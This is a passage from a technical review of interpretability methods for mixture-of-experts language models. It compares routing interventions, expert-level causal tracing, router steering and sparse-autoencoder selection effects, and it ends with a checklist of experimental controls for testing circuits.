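The disagreement also affects which interventions look worth running. Xu and colleagues used derivatives to pick the five most influential of 32 expert combinations. On Qwen, the derivatives found all five when later experts were held fixed, but only 63% of them when routing could change. On Gemma, the share fell from 98% to 78%. Taking derivatives at 20 points along the change instead of five left the error on Qwen practically the same, because the derivatives miss the jumps. A predictor that estimated the new router scores and reapplied the selection rule did better, finding 79% on Qwen and 83% on Gemma. But it took more computation than running the altered model,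 so running the model is the better choice for testing a circuit.

### Restoring one expert's output

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used fixed routing to test whether a fact depends on a single expert. Their prompts came from CounterFact, which pairs each fact with a false alternative. For example, after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the model should prefer "Virginia" to "Milan", and the difference between the two logits measures this preference.

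They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which weakened the preference, and then restored parts of the undisturbed run at the final position. The amount by which the preference recovers is the rescue score. They first restored the whole output of one expert layer at a time on 128 facts and used the results to choose a layer in each model. Within that layer, they defined expert e's contribution as the layer's output minus the output without that expert's term, and added to the noised output

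δₑ = cₑ(clean) − cₑ(noised)

When an expert's term was removed, the router could not pick a replacement, and the other experts' weights were not rescaled. The table gives results on 128 other facts per model.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Expert singled out | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from that expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
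| Advantage over other experts running on the prompt | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for about half of the layer's rescue. It still outperformed the running expert with the closest routing weight by 0.188 after the researchers scaled both patches to the same length. A patch taken from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032). In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than the other running expert. Restoring both experts from the clean run recovered 0.461, on average 0.303 more than restoring randomly chosen pairs. The effect in Mixtral therefore comes from the pair, so a graph that attributed it to one expert would be misleading.

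However, the noise reduced Qwen3's preference by about 5.7 logits on average, and patching expert 69 restored only about 8% of that loss. Patching the whole layer restored about 16%. Lu and colleagues report that patching the expert never made the true answer Qwen3's top prediction. Most of the recall must depend on other layers or positions.

The design also doesn't test routing. The noise alone changed the pair of experts Mixtral selected in 70 of the 128 cases. When an expert ran only in the clean run, the patch added its output even though the router hadn't selected that expert in the noised run. The score shows that this output can help, but not that the model would have used the expert. Lu and colleagues say their results don't describe natural re-routing.

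### Intervening on the router

A more obvious way to test an expert's role is to change the router's choice directly. Ternovtsii and Bilak did this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), using small models they had trained. The models have about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts, each with a single neuron. The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Decoding an expert's output vector into words suggests a label for it. For example, one expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

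They validated the labels with four interventions. Two of them leave the selection in that layer alone:

- Deleting an expert's weights. Removing one expert on a medical prompt cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.
- Rewriting its output vector. Doing this to an expert for places cut the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

The other two change the routing:

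- Blocking an expert, so that the router has to do without it. This reduced the probability of time words by 33.7% for one expert and of place words by 23.2% for another.
- Steering a token's position towards an expert. For time words, this raised the probability by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, some of them on unrelated subjects such as recipes.

The agreement between the two kinds of intervention is encouraging, but the control for blocking is weak. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but at most a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so the random expert probably wasn't running. A fairer control would compare the blocked expert with others that were running, as Lu and colleagues did. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words also did almost nothing, apparently because they rarely ran on the test prompts.

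Steering also shows that moving a token towards one expert can affect the other experts in the same layer, because it changes the token's distance from all of them. Steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. Adding a place expert in the same layer cut the gain to 41%, but adding a number expert in a different layer only reduced it to 513%. Ordinary linear routers allowed steering of similar strength, but with them the researchers had to run prompts to find the relevant experts. They don't claim that any of this holds for billion-parameter models, whose experts usually have hundreds of neurons each.

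A routing change can also change a model's answer without confirming the explanation behind it. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked nine mixture-of-experts models, including Gemma 4 26B-A4B and both gpt-oss models, to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. In eight, a simple classifier could tell correct from incorrect steps using the router scores. The researchers then copied router scores from one solution into the model's run on another and let the model select experts from the copied scores. Doing this in every layer changed the judgment in all nine models, by more than a random change of the same size.

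Du and colleagues tested whether the judgment follows what the router scores encode about correctness. They kept the receiving text the same and compared scores copied from a correct step with scores copied from an incorrect one. The difference was clear in only one of the nine models. When they instead copied the residual stream at a single layer, the difference was clear in eight.

The comparison is necessary because measuring only how far an edit moves a judgment towards the other step's label can mislead. Suppose a model scores a right step +1, towards "correct", and a wrong step −1, towards "incorrect". An edit that simply disrupts the computation and sends both scores to 0 moves each score towards the other, as if it had transferred the label.

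### Features near a selection threshold

Features in a graph can also have selection boundaries, because many sparse autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a feature's margin as how far its score must move before the feature enters or leaves this selection.

Li studied pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small dense Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, because an entering feature jumps from zero to about the cutoff. A standard attribution graph leaves out these jumps because it keeps the same set of active features as before the intervention. On one pair, its predictions had a median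 error of 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Li's margin graph adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects features again, which cut the error to 0.121.

A slight change in the input or the intervention can therefore replace some of the nodes in such a graph, and so can retraining. Li translated graphs between autoencoders trained from different random starts. The translation preserved 85% of a graph's squared strength when the second graph kept all its features, but 47% when it kept only its selected features. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop. Two graphs can thus look different even when the underlying directions largely agree. Autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score mostly avoid the problem, because their features increase gradually from zero.

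Selecting the active features again after the intervention did not improve predictions of the model's answer. On subject-verb agreement, the margin graph's predicted activations gave an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error at its old value, so this cancellation could not occur.

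Swapping autoencoder features can largely be a change in how we describe the computation, whereas swapping experts changes the vector that the model's own layer outputs. This would explain why accounting for new selections made Li's predictions of the answer worse but reduced Xu and colleagues' error by 22% to 63%. In an expert model, a researcher should let the routers choose again, but shouldn't treat every new autoencoder feature as a change in the computation.

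Wording can also change which features are strongest. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for paraphrases that change the 20 strongest features in five model families. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap between the original and new sets to between 0.37 and 0.79, where 1 means identical sets. At 0.37, about 11 of the 20 features remain. Some of this reflects a real change in the model's behavior, since the predicted next word also changed for 21% of these paraphrases.

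### Controls for a convincing test

Suppose a graph of an expert model suggests that a feature raises the score of an answer through one particular expert. A convincing test would include the following controls:

- Write the recorded activations back unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same. This catches errors in the software, and Du and colleagues did it.
- Run each intervention with experts and weights fixed, with only the experts fixed, and with free routing. Report how many layers changed their experts.
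- Vary the strength and record where experts switch. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that forcing an expert in is a stronger intervention than forcing one out. In the three-expert example, raising C's score to match A's gives C a weight of 0.5, nearly twice what it has when it narrowly enters.
- Compare the feature or expert with others that are active on the same prompt, with similar routing weights and patches of equal length. For changes to router scores, make the same change to an equal number of random experts, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) does.
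- Repeat the intervention with activations from an unrelated fact, or with the opposite label on the same text. The effect should disappear or reverse.
- Choose the circuit on one set of prompts and test it on others, including paraphrases that leave the model's answer unchanged.
- Report what share of the original effect the circuit accounts for, and whether the model's answer changed.

None of these studies combines all the controls. Lu and colleagues made the most careful comparisons between experts but never let the router choose again after removing one. Xu and colleagues ran the same interventions with fixed and free routing but replaced whole experts and did not test features from a graph.
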